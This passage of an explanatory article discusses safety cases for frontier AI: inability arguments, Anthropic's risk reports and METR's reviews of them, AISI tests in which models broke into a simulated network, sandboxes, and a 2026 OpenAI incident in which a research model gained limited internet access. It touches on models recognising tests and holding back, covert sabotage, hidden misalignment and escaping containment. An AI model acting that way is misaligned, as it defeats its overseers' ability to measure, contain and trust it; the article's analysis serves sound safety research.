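The list of hazards may also be incomplete. Suppose the first four claims are all true, but the assistant also writes notes for the nurses. If it wrongly records that a patient has had no painkiller since morning, a nurse may give a tablet by hand and cause an overdose.

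This hazard also makes the language model's behaviour matter again. The safety case assumed nothing about which rates the model would choose, because the limiter would correct any that were too high. But no short program can check whether a note is true. The supplier may also update the model without notice, which Lee and colleagues list among the reasons traditional safety cases fit AI badly. After such an update, the proof about the limiter still holds, but any evidence about the notes may no longer hold.

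### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

Developers of the most capable models often rely on an *inability argument*, which Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out in 2024. If a model can't cause some harm whatever it tries, developers don't have to predict what it will try. The argument over-approximates the whole behaviour space by allowing for everything the model is able to do. It therefore works equally well for honest and deceptive models, however many prompts are possible, and requires only a reliable upper limit on the model's abilities.

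Testers usually look for this limit with tasks easier than the harm. If a model with good tools and many attempts can't break into a small, badly defended computer network, it probably can't break into a bank's. One test can then support a conclusion about many harder tasks, much as a bridge that holds a heavy load can be expected to hold lighter ones. However, tasks can't be ranked by difficulty for a model as reliably as loads can be ranked by weight. A model may fail an easy task because it misread the instructions, lacked the right tools, or recognised the test and held back. Failure is therefore weak evidence of inability unless the testers made a serious effort to help the model succeed, although a single success is enough to disprove the claim of inability.

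Anthropic calls the risk assessments of its own models risk reports, not safety cases. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it met a level fixed in advance. They found it reassuring that Claude Opus 4 probably couldn't carry out complex sabotage undetected, but did not consider this sufficient by itself.

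Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that hidden misalignment across most situations is "very unlikely" and that, if it did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The seventh, that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, is a judgement, like the hospital's list of hazards.

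METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that catastrophic risk from the models was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. (Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.)

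Why the risk is low affects what to expect from the next model. Training that keeps the risk low might also work on a more capable model, but reassurance based on limited ability disappears as ability grows.

Measuring that ability is also getting harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's August report, could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit from the tasks. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

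In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought the models might have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold months earlier, and could not rule this out even with extensive access to private data.

### How quickly a limit can give way

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no planted way in.

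On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into this network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

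The results show that an inability argument can become outdated within months. A safety case that relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures might still be correct for that model, but it would be no use for GPT-6 Astra. The results don't show that the models could defeat a well-staffed security team, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start.

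A limit may also stop holding well before an outside test shows it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, had already rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to get that rating. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules then required stronger safeguards.

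A developer who can argue that a model is unable to do something doesn't have to examine the many ways the model might behave. Once the developer can no longer argue this, it has to argue either that safeguards would stop the model or that the model wouldn't try. For the first argument, the developer has to account for every attack the model might think of. For the second, it has to predict the model's choices in situations nobody has tested.

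### Understanding the system or guarding it

Bloomfield and Rushby describe an older tradition of safety engineering, which they call the *dependability* perspective. It requires near-complete understanding of how a system's critical parts behave. They say this is considered infeasible for machine learning, so engineers in this tradition try to trust the learned parts as little as possible and surround them with simpler components, called guards, to block dangerous actions. The hospital's limiter and the verified backup controller for a car, described earlier, are examples.

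Bloomfield and Rushby call the alternative the *trustworthiness* perspective, in which developers train, test and analyse the AI until they have some confidence in the AI itself. They think both perspectives have merit and that real systems will mix them. For instance, a self-driving car's guard has to recognise other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning. They suggest putting simpler guards around that guard, and still simpler ones around those, until the last can be an ordinary program that engineers fully understand.

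This works best when a simple measurement separates safe actions from dangerous ones. A program can easily block bank transfers above £1,000 or stop a robot arm at the edge of its cage. A guard against lies in an assistant's notes would probably have to be another language model, and it is hard to say what simpler program could guard that model. The hospital could instead require nurses to check the pump's own log before giving a tablet. The guard would then not have to determine whether the note was true, but the safety case would need evidence that nurses check the log.

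AI developers mostly build their safety cases one model at a time, from capability tests, evidence about training, and monitoring. They also use guards, especially *sandboxes*, which are computer environments meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside. In principle, a sandbox works regardless of the model's goals. But a sandbox is itself software, so a model that can find unknown flaws in software might find one there. An argument that relies on a sandbox may therefore include a hidden inability argument that the model can't break out.

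OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI uses its strongest models to search continually for ways out of the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These searches are only tests, so they can't show that there is no way out. To show that, engineers would need a proof about the sandbox, like the one for the operating system core seL4, and evidence that the hardware works as the proof assumes.

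OpenAI also introduced safety cases in November, and it now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. Its September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, say that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. So OpenAI's use of the term doesn't mean that its safety cases meet those industries' standards.

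### When a persuasive case hides a weak assumption

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service, and a long, well-organised document can make a weak assumption hard to notice. In 2006, for example, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that those who prepared the case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case largely as paperwork.

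One remedy is to look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a step. A defeater can be evidence that a claim is false, or a reason why the evidence doesn't support it. For example, a reviewer of the hospital's case might ask what happens if someone records a weight in pounds as if it were kilograms. The limiter would then allow 2.2 times the correct maximum. If staff at the audited hospital only use kilograms, 30,000 correct records there are weak evidence about a hospital that uses both. The engineers could make the limiter reject any weight that differs greatly from the patient's last one, but they'd need another solution for new patients.

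Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to challenge a case in this way until it is *indefeasible*, roughly meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. This is a high standard for claims about a large language model. Anthropic's report names several defeaters for its own case, including that the models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Naming these doubts helps readers find the weak points in the case but doesn't resolve the doubts.

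Another remedy is to quantify the doubt about each step. Suppose the hospital's engineers estimate the chance that each claim is false at 0.1 percent for the proof, 5 percent for each of the two statistical claims, 5 percent for the model of the body and 10 percent for the list of hazards. The chance that at least one is false is then no more than the sum, 25.1 percent, so the engineers can be at least about 75 percent confident in the case. They can also use these estimates to decide where more work would help. Perfecting the proof would add 0.1 percentage points to their confidence, while a better search for hazards could add up to 10.

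Confidence in a conclusion falls quickly as the number of claims it requires grows. If a conclusion requires twenty claims to be true, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 36 percent.

Separate lines of evidence for the *same* claim can instead raise confidence, but only to the extent that they don't share a weakness. Anthropic supports its claim that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of the models' alignment. From each line alone, it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If each line alone would cut the odds of misalignment to a third, four independent lines would together cut them to one eighty-first. But if all four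 relied on the same tests to detect misalignment, and those tests could be fooled, they might all fail together, like the separately written programs that made the same mistakes.

Numbers like these can give a false impression of precision. A doubt of 5 percent may come from thousands of trials, while a doubt of 10 percent about whether a list of hazards is complete may be a guess. The hospital could check such guesses against how often earlier reviews missed a hazard that later turned up. Developers of frontier models have few earlier cases to learn from and no record of catastrophes to check their estimates against.

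Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field isn't ready to rely on formal cases. Cotra says that AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove cleanly, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence so that readers can judge it for themselves instead of having to trust the evaluators' verdict. METR's October review shows why publishing evidence matters, because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
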